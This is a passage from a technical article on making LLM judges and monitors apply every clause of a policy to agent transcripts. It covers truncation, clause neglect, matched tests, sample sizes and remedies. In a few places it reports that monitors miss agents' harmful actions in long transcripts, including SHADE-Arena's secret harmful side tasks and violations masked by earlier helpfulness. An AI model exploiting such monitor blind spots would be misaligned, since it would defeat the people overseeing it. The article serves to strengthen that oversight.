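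*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well judges assess each step of an agent's work. On the longest quarter of the records, accuracy on individual steps fell by about 4 to 13 points, depending on the judge, and accuracy in finding the first error fell by about 11 to 22 points. The larger drop could occur even if extra text had no effect on how well a judge assesses each step. Suppose a judge is right about any step 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will correctly find a first error at step 5 in 77% of cases, but one at step 15 in only 46%, because it has to judge more steps correctly.

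That would not explain the smaller drop on individual steps. Longer records may contain harder steps, but judges in the paper also overlooked small policy violations in long text. Gemini's accuracy fell substantially without reasoning and stayed fairly stable with it, which suggests that at least some judges can compensate by reasoning.

In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges chose the better of two agent records. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. As with Long-RewardBench, scores below chance suggest that something besides ordinary misjudgment, such as invalid answers, may have contributed.

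The paper also found that judges often did not penalise a safety violation at the end of a long record if the agent had behaved well until then. Position doesn't easily explain this, because text near the end of a long input usually has an advantage. The paper's explanation is that the agent's earlier helpfulness hid the violation from the judge. If so, the judge may have read the violation but given it too little weight, and moving the record elsewhere in the prompt probably wouldn't help.

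In 2026 tests, models monitoring AI agents also missed more of the agents' harmful actions in longer transcripts, with large differences between models.

### Judging a shorter version of the record

Another way to study length is to have a judge read the same events in fewer words. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each agent's record into a factual account of about 1,100 tokens without knowing which policies the account would be checked against. A judge then applied one policy at a time to either the account or the full record. The same model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, wrote the accounts and judged both versions.

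The study used 900 records from three benchmarks and eight sets of policies. The researchers measured how well the judge's suspicion scores separated violations from compliant records, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the short accounts, the judge did significantly better on four of the eight sets and not significantly differently on the other four. On policies that required combining several facts, such as whether the agent had emailed someone the user never mentioned, its score on this scale rose from 0.706 to 0.777. The records for these policies had a median length of about 27,800 tokens and came from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task.

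The improvement seems to come more from picking out the relevant actions than from shortening the prompt. The largest gains, of about 0.15, came from customer-service records with a median of less than 4,000 tokens. The judge also improved on full records when the researchers told it to list the relevant actions before deciding. On the SHADE-Arena policies, it then scored 0.772 with the full record and 0.780 with the short account.

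Short accounts also save money when a developer has many policies to check. Checking a short account of one SHADE-Arena record against eight policies separately took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens, including those used to write the account. Rereading the full record for each policy took 240,000.

But the accounts sometimes left out evidence from long tool outputs and from message contents. Im's digest carries the same risk, though there a fixed character limit, rather than a model, determines what is left out. Nagarajan and colleagues also found that when a policy required counting orders or adding up payments, a larger model with 31 billion parameters did better with full customer-service records than the smaller model did with short accounts.

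## How to find missing or neglected rules

A developer can find out why a judge misses violations by ruling out one cause at a time. Token counts and markers show whether the rules reached the judge. This check has to come first, because missing text can look like neglect in every later test. Judging the same violations with a short prompt and then a long one shows how much the extra text lowers recall. Violations that the judge misses even with the short prompt are mostly errors of judgment.

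*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested LPG-4B, a small policy classifier that names the rules behind its verdicts. It measured how well the classifier's scores separated violations from compliant conversations in DynaBench, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LPG-4B scored 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with a policy from an unrelated case, and 0.913 with no policy. Sadhu and colleagues think the policy mostly pushed useful parts of the conversation out of the classifier's 1,024-token window, so the lower scores may not mean that it can't use rules. Token counts for each case would help confirm that explanation.

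### Token counts and markers

The developer can find cut text by comparing the token count of the original files with the number of input tokens the server reports. In the 60-clause example, the instructions, policy and transcript add up to 17,384 tokens. If the server reports 14,384, something has removed 3,000. The count has to use the judge's own tokenizer, because another model's may split the text differently. Servers also add a few formatting tokens to each message, so sending a short prompt first helps the developer measure the normal difference.

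The count should start before any code shortens the text. In the tau2-bench case, the 800-character cap shortened the text before the prompt was built, so a developer who counted only the finished prompt would have found nothing wrong.

To find out which text is missing, the developer can put a short random string at the end of each part of the input (the instructions, the policy and the transcript) and check that all three strings survive preprocessing. A token count doesn't show this. With an open model, the developer can turn the tokens the model receives back into text and search it for the strings.

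End markers catch only some cuts. In the 60-clause example, if the software keeps the start of the text, the transcript's end marker disappears. If it keeps the end, the judge loses clauses 1 to 15, but the marker after clause 60 survives. A cut in the middle removes clauses 36 to 50 and leaves every end marker in place. Also putting a marker after each clause would catch all three cuts and, at five tokens per marker, add 300 tokens to the policy.

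Developers usually can't inspect what a hosted server passes to the model, but they can ask the judge to list the markers in a separate call. If the markers are random strings, a complete list is strong evidence that all the text around them arrived. Numbered markers are less reliable because a model could continue the sequence without having received it. An incomplete list is harder to interpret, since the model may have overlooked a marker, but a run of consecutive missing markers points to a cut. Developers should include the longest transcripts, because a prompt with a short transcript may fit without a cut.

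### One clause, then the whole policy

Once the developer has confirmed that the text reaches the judge, they can test for neglect by showing the judge the same violation in two different prompts. Suppose there are 100 records in which an agent opened an account using only a customer's name. For each record, one prompt contains the instructions, the rule against this and the record. The other replaces that single rule with the whole policy. Both prompts require the judge to name every broken rule, so flagging a record for some other reason doesn't count as catching this violation.

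If the judge flags 95 of 100 violations when the prompt contains only the relevant clause, and 85 when it contains the whole policy, clause recall falls by 10 points. The five misses with the shorter prompt are errors of judgment or labeling mistakes. The shorter prompt should include any definition or exception the clause depends on, because otherwise it tests a different rule.

*SafePyramid* reports large differences of this kind for small models. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time and 23.6% with the full policy. The 20-billion-parameter version fell from 44.5% to 22.5%. Frontier models were less affected by the full policy. *RubricEval* (2026) also finds that judges are less accurate when they check a whole list of criteria in one call than when they check each criterion separately.

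Checking criteria separately doesn't always change a study's conclusions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models grade material from nine human-labelled datasets, both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric. Both methods led to the same main conclusion, that much cheaper decision models can often replace language models as judges. That doesn't rule out some loss of accuracy. The rubrics also averaged only about five criteria per item, so the result may not hold for a policy with 60 clauses. The study repeated a tenth of the whole-rubric requests to measure how much verdicts changed by chance, which is useful in any matched test.

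### Compliant cases

A judge that flags everything has perfect recall, so the test also needs compliant cases. The most useful ones differ from a violation only in the detail that determines compliance. Sadhu and colleagues built 200 sets of four such cases, each set pairing two rules with the same two scenarios. In one set, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant accounts below a certain balance, and the account holds $2,500.

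| Limits in the rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

Neither the rule nor the scenario determines the answer by itself. When Llama-3.1-8B had to answer with a single token, it never got all four cases in a set right. When it reasoned step by step, it got all four right in 74.4% of a sample of about 40 sets, so even a small model can solve the cases.

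LPG-4B flagged 182 of 200 violations from these sets, a recall of 91%. Sadhu and colleagues then replaced the violated rule with its permissive counterpart, which made the same conduct compliant. The classifier changed only 13 of the 182 verdicts, so the other 169 were false alarms that measuring recall alone would not have revealed.

The false-alarm rate also helps explain a fall in recall. Suppose that when the judge is given the whole policy, recall drops from 95% to 85% and the false-alarm rate drops from 12% to 2%. The gap between the two rates is still 83 points, so the judge has become more lenient but, by this measure, separates violations from compliant cases as well as before. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 12%, the gap would have shrunk to 73 points, and the judge would have become worse at telling them apart with the longer prompt.

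### Removing the rule

The deletion test by Li and colleagues showed that a judge can catch a violation without using the relevant clause, so its recall could stay high even if software removed the clause. Sadhu and colleagues ran a similar test on LPG-4B. When they removed the violated rule and left four unrelated ones, only 44.5% of LPG-4B's "unsafe" verdicts changed to "safe".

Deleting any text might change some verdicts, so the test needs a control. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes one. The benchmark has language models build agents for simulated businesses, and the researchers tested whether its answer labels followed from the policies those models received. A model split each policy into separate rules, each with an exact quotation that the researchers checked against the source. A judge then received the rules, the facts of a case and its label. It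 decided whether the label followed from the rules, contradicted them or was not covered by them, and listed the rules that the label needed.

The researchers removed those rules and asked again, for up to three rounds. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen rules. A label depends on the listed rules if it follows from the full policy and still follows without the randomly chosen rules, but no longer follows without the listed ones.

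The label followed from the policy in 59 of 60 invoice reviews, 34 of 50 customer-call records and 28 of 50 contract reviews. The contract labels came from an older dataset with broader definitions than the policy, which limited the scores an agent could get by following the policy. Srivastava and colleagues don't report separate figures for the removal step or the random control, so their results don't show how well that part of the method works.

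The paper also warns that a failure doesn't always mean the policy has a gap. The label may be wrong, the model may have extracted the rules incorrectly, or the judge may have made a mistake. The judge also sees the label, so it can find a justification for an ambiguous one.

The check was designed for labels, but a developer could apply the same control to a judge's verdicts, without showing the judge the label. If removing the relevant clause changes a verdict but removing random clauses does not, the verdict probably depends on that clause. If both removals change it, the judge may be reacting to any edit of the prompt.

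### Position and padding

If recall falls when the whole policy is included, the developer can test whether the clause's position is the cause by moving the clause and changing nothing else. Every clause in the 60-clause policy has 200 tokens, so swapping clause 5 with clause 30, and then with clause 58, keeps the length constant. The developer has to update any cross-references by number. The developer can also run this test on the transcript by moving the violation to an earlier or later point where it would still break the rule.

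A criterion's position can affect its score even in a short list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that scored stories on six criteria and summaries on four. It reports that a criterion's place in the list had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. Such an effect can still be small, so the developer also needs to know its size.

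Average accuracy can hide the effect of reordering policies. When Li and colleagues reordered the policies given to Qwen3-4B with reasoning, its accuracy barely changed, but its verdicts on individual cases were consistent only 89% of the time.

To test the effect of length, the developer keeps the single clause and adds irrelevant text before it until the prompt is as long as the one with the whole policy. This keeps the clause next to the transcript, so only the length changes. Padding after the clause would also separate it from the transcript. The clause should be in the same place in the full-policy prompt.

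| Prompt | Clause recall |
|---|---|
| Clause alone | 95% |
| Clause and irrelevant text | 91% |
| Whole policy, same total length | 85% |

Here the added length accounts for 4 points of the drop. The other 6 come from having real rules in the prompt, perhaps because the judge confuses similar clauses or applies an exception that doesn't fit. Shortening the transcript would do little to recover those 6 points.

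A judge that doesn't use its policy can still pass tests that reorder the rules or add irrelevant ones. LPG-4B gave the same verdict in 92.5% of cases after Sadhu and colleagues reordered its rules, and adding irrelevant rules changed only 2.7% of its "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but its verdicts were just as stable when they should have changed.

### How many cases to test

Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall in recall from 95% to 85%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, which limits false positives, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it exists. If different violations go into the short and full prompts, the number needed for each is approximately:

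n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.85)² ≈ 138

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A slightly more conservative version of the formula gives 141, so the developer needs about 140 independent violations per condition, or 280 in total.

Giving the same violations to both prompts can reduce this number, because pairing keeps differences in case difficulty from affecting the comparison. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired verdicts, counts only the cases where the two verdicts differ. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) use it in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* to compare judges on cases where both gave a readable answer.

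If the full policy makes the judge miss six violations it had caught, and catch none it had missed, the probability that random changes would produce a result at least this one-sided is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five new misses instead of six, the probability is about 6%, which is above the 5% limit. If the full policy makes the judge miss 10% of violations it had caught and catch no new ones, the developer needs 78 cases to have an 80% chance of seeing at least six new misses. The saving shrinks when verdicts also change in the other direction.

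| Caught only with the single clause | Caught only with the whole policy | Violations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | about 80 |
| 12% | 2% | about 110 |
| 14.25% | 4.25% | about 140 |

Recall falls by 10 points in every row. The last row shows what you'd expect if a judge's errors with one prompt were unrelated to its errors with the other. In that case, pairing doesn't reduce the number of violations needed per condition, but it still halves the number someone has to collect, because each violation is used in both conditions.

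The cases have to be independent. Ten rewordings of one record provide much less information than ten different records, because the judge is likely to make the same mistake on every rewording.

Testing all 405 rules in the Model Spec this thoroughly, with 80 violations each, would take 32,400 violations. A smaller first step is to test three violations per rule, or 1,215 in total. A judge with 95% recall has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing all three, so three misses are a good reason to look for a missing clause. This screen won't reliably find a fall in recall from 95% to 85%, so the developer should save the larger samples for rules where a miss would do the most harm. Testing 60 clauses with no real losses would produce about three false positives at the 5% significance level, so the developer also has to correct for the number of tests.

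### Checks that miss the problem

Repeating the same call doesn't reveal a missing or neglected rule. The tau2-bench judge that gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time was consistently lenient. Yang and colleagues found that a majority vote among repeated calls barely improved accuracy. On one test, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The Qwen3 judges' errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 across repeated calls, where 1 would mean that the calls always fail on the same cases.

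High average accuracy on short cases is also weak evidence that a judge uses the policy. Short cases may never trigger truncation, and a judge may get them right without the policy. Sadhu and colleagues trained a simple model on word frequencies in some DynaBench test conversations, without any policy text, and tested it on the others. It scored 0.982, where 1 is perfect. They judged that shortcuts like this made four of the seven public compliance benchmarks they examined unsuitable for testing whether a detector uses the rules.

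LPG-4B named the right clause in 91% to 95% of cases, but its verdict hardly depended on what that clause permitted. So when developers read a judge's written rationale to see which rule it applied, as many do, the content of the named clause may not have determined the verdict.

Rationales can also change for irrelevant reasons. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries, one by a language model and one by older software that extracts sentences. They kept the summaries the same but showed them with their true sources, swapped sources, an uninformative badge, or no label. They also compared the explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same. They report that judges often adapted their reasoning to the labels. The study concerned summaries, not policy violations, but it is a reason to test a rationale by changing the rule it cites.

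### What to report

Several 2026 papers propose standards for reporting a judge's reliability. Yang and colleagues ask for the number of valid cases, the share of answers the software could read, and the rule for handling unreadable ones. They also ask for tests that reverse the order of responses or pad them, the correlation between repeated votes, and paired statistical tests. Their padding test measures whether a judge prefers longer responses, so it doesn't replace the long-prompt test described above.

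In their own experiment with debating judges, the researchers learned why raw answers should be saved. When the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for response A. The researchers hadn't saved the raw answers, so they couldn't tell how much of the apparent benefit of debate came from these default votes.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns against reporting Cohen's kappa without testing consistency and the effect of swapping the responses. Its published records include each verdict, the judge's reasoning and the raw response. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) calls for separate evidence of valid output, behaviour on cloned inputs and usefulness for the intended task. In its 102-row study, the results passed every clone test but failed both strict tests of usefulness. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) offers an open-source library for building such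 tests. Its preliminary experiments found no judge configuration that was reliable under every change to formatting and wording.

An average error rate can hide where the errors occur. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested four judges on comparisons of summaries and looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When judging coherence, Mistral-Small produced cycles in 4.1% of possible triples, about 2.3 per document. But half the documents had no cycles, while the worst had them in 30.4% of its triples. Gupta and Kumar therefore recommend reporting the share of documents with at least one cycle and the full distribution across documents. The equivalent for a judge that applies a policy is reporting recall for each clause.

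They also calculate a range of scores likely to include the human score, and suggest that people review cases with wide ranges. The correlation between the width of the range and the size of the error was 0.58 across all the data, but between −0.01 and 0.34 within single criteria. The ranges are therefore better at showing which criteria are hard to judge than which individual cases are.

Yang and colleagues' list doesn't include token counts or clause recall, so a developer whose judge reads a long policy would have to add them. For each clause, the developer's report could give the number of violations tested, and the recall and false-alarm rate with the clause alone and with the whole policy. It should also state how many calls had a missing marker or an unexplained difference in token count. *Reliability without Validity* notes that hosted models can change after an evaluation, so the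 report needs the date and model version. The developer has to repeat the tests when the model or the policy changes.

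## How to make a judge apply every rule

If tests show that software cut part of the rules or the record, the developer has to make room for the missing text or withhold the verdict. If the judge received a clause but didn't apply it, asking about fewer clauses at a time often helps. Most remedies also introduce new errors, such as extra false alarms.

### Reserving space and withholding verdicts

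A developer can prevent most cuts by calculating how much space the record has before any code shortens it. In the 60-clause example, the instructions, policy and answer leave room for a 2,000-token transcript in the 16,384-token window. If the transcript is longer, the software should return "no verdict" with the reason instead of calling the judge.

The rest of the system has to accept that third result. A database or training script that allows only "pass" and "fail" will turn a missing verdict into one or the other. Nine of Rao and Callison-Burch's requests to DeepSeek failed, and the software recorded three of them as unmet criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) assigned a random label whenever their software couldn't read a judge's answer. That is defensible for scoring a benchmark, but in a moderation system those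 labels would be made-up verdicts.

The software should decide when to withhold a verdict, because the judge may have no sign that text is missing. In the tau2-bench study, the prompt described a shortened transcript as the full one. A "cannot assess" option is still worth offering in case the judge does notice a gap. Rao and Callison-Burch offered one, and each of their three language models declined to answer, or answered "not applicable", between 12 and 29 times in about 5,000 checks. They didn't test incomplete input, so these numbers don't show how often the models would decline when text was missing.

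The developer then has to send the withheld cases to a model with a larger window or to a person, since leaving them out would bias the results. A different model may be stricter or more lenient. Peng and colleagues found that, when judging records of coding agents, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. If long transcripts go to the stricter model, they will seem to contain more violations than short ones even if they don't. The developer can measure the difference by running both models on a sample of short transcripts.

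### Fewer clauses per call

If the judge skips clauses in a long policy, the developer can split the policy across several calls, each with the full transcript. The table shows the total input for the 5,000-token transcript and the longest transcript that fits in the 16,384-token window with room for the answer.

| Clauses per call | Calls | Total input tokens | Longest transcript that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
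| 60 | 1 | 17,384 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 2 | 22,768 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 6 | 44,304 | 12,000 |
| 1 | 60 | 335,040 | 13,800 |

A single call with all 60 clauses would need a larger context window. Splitting the policy into smaller groups leaves room for longer transcripts, which prevents some truncation. Most of that benefit comes from the first few splits. Going from ten clauses per call to one frees only 1,800 more tokens in each call but multiplies the total input by more than seven.

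Prompt caching can lower the cost. The provider stores the model's computation for the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, so the developer has to put the instructions and the transcript first and the clause last. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price and storing them is free, the 60 single checks cost as much as about 49,000 ordinary tokens. If the clause comes before the transcript, the calls share only the 384 tokens of instructions, and the checks cost as much as about 315,000 ordinary tokens.

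Rao and Callison-Burch put each criterion before the text to be judged, so they got no caching discount on that text in nearly all of their requests to GPT-5.6 Luna. They paid slightly more for it than they would have without a cache, because OpenAI charged $0.25 per million tokens to store new text instead of the usual $0.20. Caching still reduced Luna's total cost from $3.45 to $1.84, because every request began with the same long instructions.

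Putting the transcript before the clause is cheaper, but causal masking then prevents the model from using the clause as it processes the transcript. The developer should compare both orders on the same cases.

Counting input tokens can also overstate the difference in price, because a judge writes an explanation for each criterion either way. In the same study, checking criteria one at a time took 4.9 times as many requests as checking the whole rubric at once, but cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, depending on the model. The texts were short, so rereading them added little to the cost. Input would make up much more of the bill with a 50,000-token agent log.

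### False alarms and related clauses

False alarms add up across separate checks too. If each check wrongly flags 1% of compliant transcripts, 60 independent checks will together flag 45% of them (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Keeping that figure to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% per check. The airline judge in PROBE, which read one rule at a time, wrongly flagged 73% of compliant cases, so even a 1% rate may not be achievable for some rules.

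Having a second judge check each reported violation can reduce false flags. If the second judge upholds 10% of the false reports and 95% of the true ones, the share of compliant transcripts flagged falls from 45% to about 6%, and clause recall falls from 95% to 90%.

Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and the evidence on that is mixed. When Rao and Callison-Burch examined the decision model Jev's most confident errors on graded criteria, they found that language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Peng and colleagues, who used yes-or-no criteria, found much less overlap in errors among three leading models, with averages of 16% for research reports and 21% for coding records. Part of the gap may arise because Rao and Callison-Burch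 looked at high-confidence errors, which other judges are probably most likely to share. A developer can check whether two judges share mistakes by having people review some of the violations that both reported.

Clauses that qualify one another have to stay in the same call. Suppose clause 12 forbids refunds after 24 hours, and clause 41 allows them when the airline cancels the flight. A judge given only clause 12 would flag every legitimate refund for a cancelled flight. Adding one 200-token exception or definition to each of the 60 calls raises the total input from 335,000 tokens to 347,000, so leaving exceptions out saves very little. Finding every exception is harder, because a policy may state one many pages after the rule without mentioning the rule's number.

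### Tests of single and grouped checks

Peng and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for checking one criterion at a time on long records. They built a benchmark of 2,458 cases, each with an AI system's output, one criterion and a human label. The research reports average 7,100 tokens and the coding records 49,400. With one criterion per call, the highest scores were 94.7% on reports and 89.4% on coding records, weighting met and unmet criteria equally.

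The researchers then gave six models several criteria in one call. Scores on reports changed little, with some rising and others falling. Every model did worse on coding records once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. Peng and colleagues think grouping criteria does more harm on coding records because the evidence for each criterion is spread over many tool calls, edits and failed attempts.

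This comparison used only a fifth of the benchmark. If that fifth had the same mix as the whole, it included about 29 coding cases with an unmet criterion, so a few errors could move a score by several points. One unreadable answer in a grouped call could also lead to several random labels. But since all six models lost accuracy, chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Small judges seem to need to check criteria one at a time, even for shorter material. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this method with checking all criteria at once, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B to judge answers to medical and scientific questions. Three stronger models voted on the correct labels. Checking all criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more likely to mark a criterion as met,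 regardless of its position in the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

Zhang and colleagues also trained small models on the judges' scores. Single checks produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. The training method compares eight responses to the same question and learns only from differences in their scores. Grouped checks gave more responses identical scores, which left fewer differences to learn from.

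Rao and Callison-Burch found no general advantage for either method. Accuracy clearly differed in only four of 27 comparisons. Reading the whole rubric raised two models' accuracy on learners' essays by about 6 points, but lowered one model's accuracy on long-form answers by 5.3 points and another's on assistant replies by 4.5. Their rubrics and texts were short, so the result doesn't contradict the losses on coding records.

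These results support checking clauses in groups when the material is short and the judge is capable, and one at a time when the material is a long agent log or the judge is small. Groups of fewer than ten clauses already caused losses on coding records. A group of ten is a more reasonable starting point for the 5,000-token transcript, which is closer in length to the research reports.

### Judging a long record in parts

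Another approach divides the record instead of the policy. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, an Amazon study, Domhan and Zhu (2025) had language models mark errors in machine translations. The researchers presented the same text in pieces averaging 103 tokens, as whole documents averaging 507, and in blocks of five documents averaging 2,713. The models marked far fewer errors in the long blocks than in the short pieces. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also ranked translation systems less accurately. Even the longest blocks were far shorter than the models' context windows.

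The models may have been writing too little as well as reading poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers averaged about 300 tokens when it judged a whole document at once, but totaled about 1,000 when it judged the same document in pieces. Domhan and Zhu point out that chat models rarely write long answers. A judge that has to list every broken rule in one answer might likewise stop after a few.

One remedy is to keep the full text in the prompt but ask about one sentence at a time. With this method, the number of errors the models found depended much less on text length, and on long texts the errors they marked matched human annotations better. Giving the models five worked examples of similar length helped only slightly. Training GPT-4o on texts of several lengths also largely solved the problem, much as training on long documents improved the small judges in LongRM. The tests used 2024 models,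 so newer ones may need less help.

A judge that is asked about one sentence of a translation at a time can't detect that the translator left a sentence out, because no sentence in the translation corresponds to the omission. Similarly, a judge that goes through an agent's messages one by one would miss that the agent never asked for confirmation, because no single message contains the violation. Rules that require an action need a separate question about the whole record.

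Some records are too long even for this, and the developer has to cut them into segments that the judge reads separately. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) did this with models' written reasoning, which could run to tens of thousands of tokens. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, labelled every paragraph by whether the model was solving the problem itself instead of planning a program to solve it. In a pilot, the judge repeated itself until it reached its output limit in 83% of responses with 6,000-token segments, but in 7% with 2,000-token segments. The researchers chose the shorter segments, and the judge then agreed with human labels on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

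The pilot used an earlier prompt, and longer segments also required more labels per answer, so the looping may have had more to do with output length than input length. In the main study, the judge still left 0.5% of the pieces of text without a label, and Amonkar and colleagues counted these as "none". In a policy check, the same default would count unjudged text as compliant. The software should instead check the labels against the list of pieces and ask the judge again about any piece without a label.

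Segments also separate events that a judge must consider together to apply a rule. If the customer proves their identity in the first segment and receives a refund in the fourth, a judge that reads only the fourth could report the refund as unauthorised. The developer can have the judge extract relevant events from each segment, then apply the rule to the combined list. The list resembles the short factual accounts that Nagarajan and colleagues tested and has the same weakness, because an event missing from it can't affect the verdict.

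### Selecting and reordering clauses

Retrieving only the relevant clauses keeps the prompt short without requiring many more calls, but it can leave out the clause that the agent broke. Suppose a judge catches 85% of violations when given the whole policy and 95% when given only the broken clause. Retrieval then improves recall only if it finds the broken clause in more than about 89.5% of cases (85 / 95). In the Reddit moderation test, the shortened list included the broken rule only about 42% of the time.

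Selecting clauses by what the agent did is probably safer than searching for clauses worded like the transcript. If the log contains a refund, the software can load every clause about refunds. Rules that apply to all conversations, such as checking identity, should always be in the prompt, because a transcript that breaks one may contain no words that resemble it. Someone has to keep the list that links actions to clauses up to date, or new tools and rules will be missing from it.

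A developer who wants to keep the whole policy in one call can repeat or reorder its clauses. Repeating all 60 after the transcript adds 12,000 tokens. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, repeating the question barely helped models answer from documents, so repeating the clauses could also help only a little.

Reordering may help small judges. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, grouping criteria made the 3-billion-parameter judge more lenient mainly in the early and middle parts of the list. Moving an important clause to the end could therefore make the judge stricter about it, but would push another clause into a weaker position. Changing the order from case to case would spread the misses over all the clauses, though average recall might not improve. If the policy comes first in the prompt, changing its order also prevents the provider from reusing a cached copy.

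### Judges that search the record

A judge can also use tools to search the record or inspect the system where the agent worked. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, defines this kind of judge as one that bases its verdict on the results of explicit checks. Such a judge might open a file, look up a database entry or pass part of the work to another model, so the whole record doesn't have to fit in one prompt.

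*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 516 records of agents that searched the web, managed files and databases, or used office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the judge could inspect a recreation of the system as the agent had left it. Judges with tools had F1 scores 0.13 higher on average than judges that only read the record, but still averaged only 0.72. Part of the gain probably came from evidence that the records didn't contain, such as the contents of a database, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much searching helps with a long record.

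*AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long computer-use tasks and found that letting them go back to earlier screenshots and actions was not enough by itself. A judge could confirm that the agent had produced the requested file and still overlook a forbidden step along the way. Switching the agent program running the judge also changed GPT-5.5's score by 3.7 points, even with the same prompt and cases.

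In *Agent Judge*, Gujjar and Li compare how well searching and non-searching judges detect unsupported claims and actions in their company's agent records. The company sells the searching judge, which is also called Agent Judge.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reading the record | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 searching it in Codex | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 searching it in Claude Code | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
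| Agent Judge, original rubric | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Agent Judge, revised rubric | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

With the original rubric, the company's product barely beat GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4 read the record. Most of the improvement came after five rounds of revising the rubric using feedback such as human labels. Gujjar and Li don't report how the ordinary judge performed with the revised rubric, or whether the revisions and the test used different records. GPT-5.4 also had lower recall when it searched the record in Codex than when it read it, possibly because it didn't open the parts it needed.

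A judge that searches the record can miss evidence even if no software truncates the text. The developer should log which parts the judge opened. If it never opened the messages about a refund, a verdict of "compliant" isn't evidence that the refund was allowed.

The gain from revising the rubric suggests that clearer criteria may also improve poor judgment, which more space and shorter prompts don't fix. Peng and colleagues found that leading models often accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. Spelling out what counts as compliance may prevent both errors. A general instruction to be strict is less reliable. On coding records, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

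### Programmed checks

A program can replace the judge for some clauses. It can read a log of any length without missing an entry, and it works best for rules about amounts, dates and the order of actions. The program that caught every forbidden change in the tau2-bench study needed advance information about whether each task called for a change. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* suggests that a live service could supply this information by specifying which types of request should lead to a change.

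The program should examine the agent's actions as well as the final result. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a study of the same airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the database ended up correct. Im's paper also describes systems that enforce rules while the agent runs. In one of these, AgentSpec, each rule specifies a trigger, a condition to test and what to do if the condition isn't met.

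A program and a judge can also check a single clause together. Suppose an agent must get confirmation before cancelling a booking. A program can find each successful cancellation and the messages just before it. The judge then reads only those messages and decides whether a reply such as "fine, go ahead" counts as confirmation. If the customer might have confirmed much earlier, the program has to pass along more of the conversation.

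If programs can check 20 of the 60 clauses, judging the other 40 with one check each takes about 223,000 input tokens instead of 335,000. With a 1% false-alarm rate per clause, the judge flags 33% of compliant transcripts instead of 45%, not counting the programs' errors.

A program makes the same mistake every time. If the airline adds a second cancellation tool and nobody updates the program, it will miss every booking cancelled with the new tool. The developer can guard against this by making the program withhold a verdict whenever the log contains a call to a tool it doesn't recognise.

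### A combined procedure

The table lists these remedies in order, with the support for each step. The experiments tested steps separately, so a developer has to measure how well the whole sequence works.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Use programs for clauses about recorded actions | Tested on customer-service agents |
| 2. Count tokens and withhold the verdict if anything is missing or too long | Follows from the window limit |
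| 3. Keep related clauses together, in small groups for short records and singly for long ones | Grouping tested on reports and coding records; keeping exceptions with their rules is reasoning |
| 4. Require a verdict for every clause, and repeat the call if one is missing | Reasoning, prompted by missing labels in the study of models' reasoning |
| 5. Check reported violations with another judge or a person | Mixed results for a second judge |
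| 6. Send withheld cases to a model with a larger window or a person | Reasoning; the two judges may differ in strictness |
| 7. Measure recall and false alarms for each clause over the whole sequence | Uses the matched tests described earlier |

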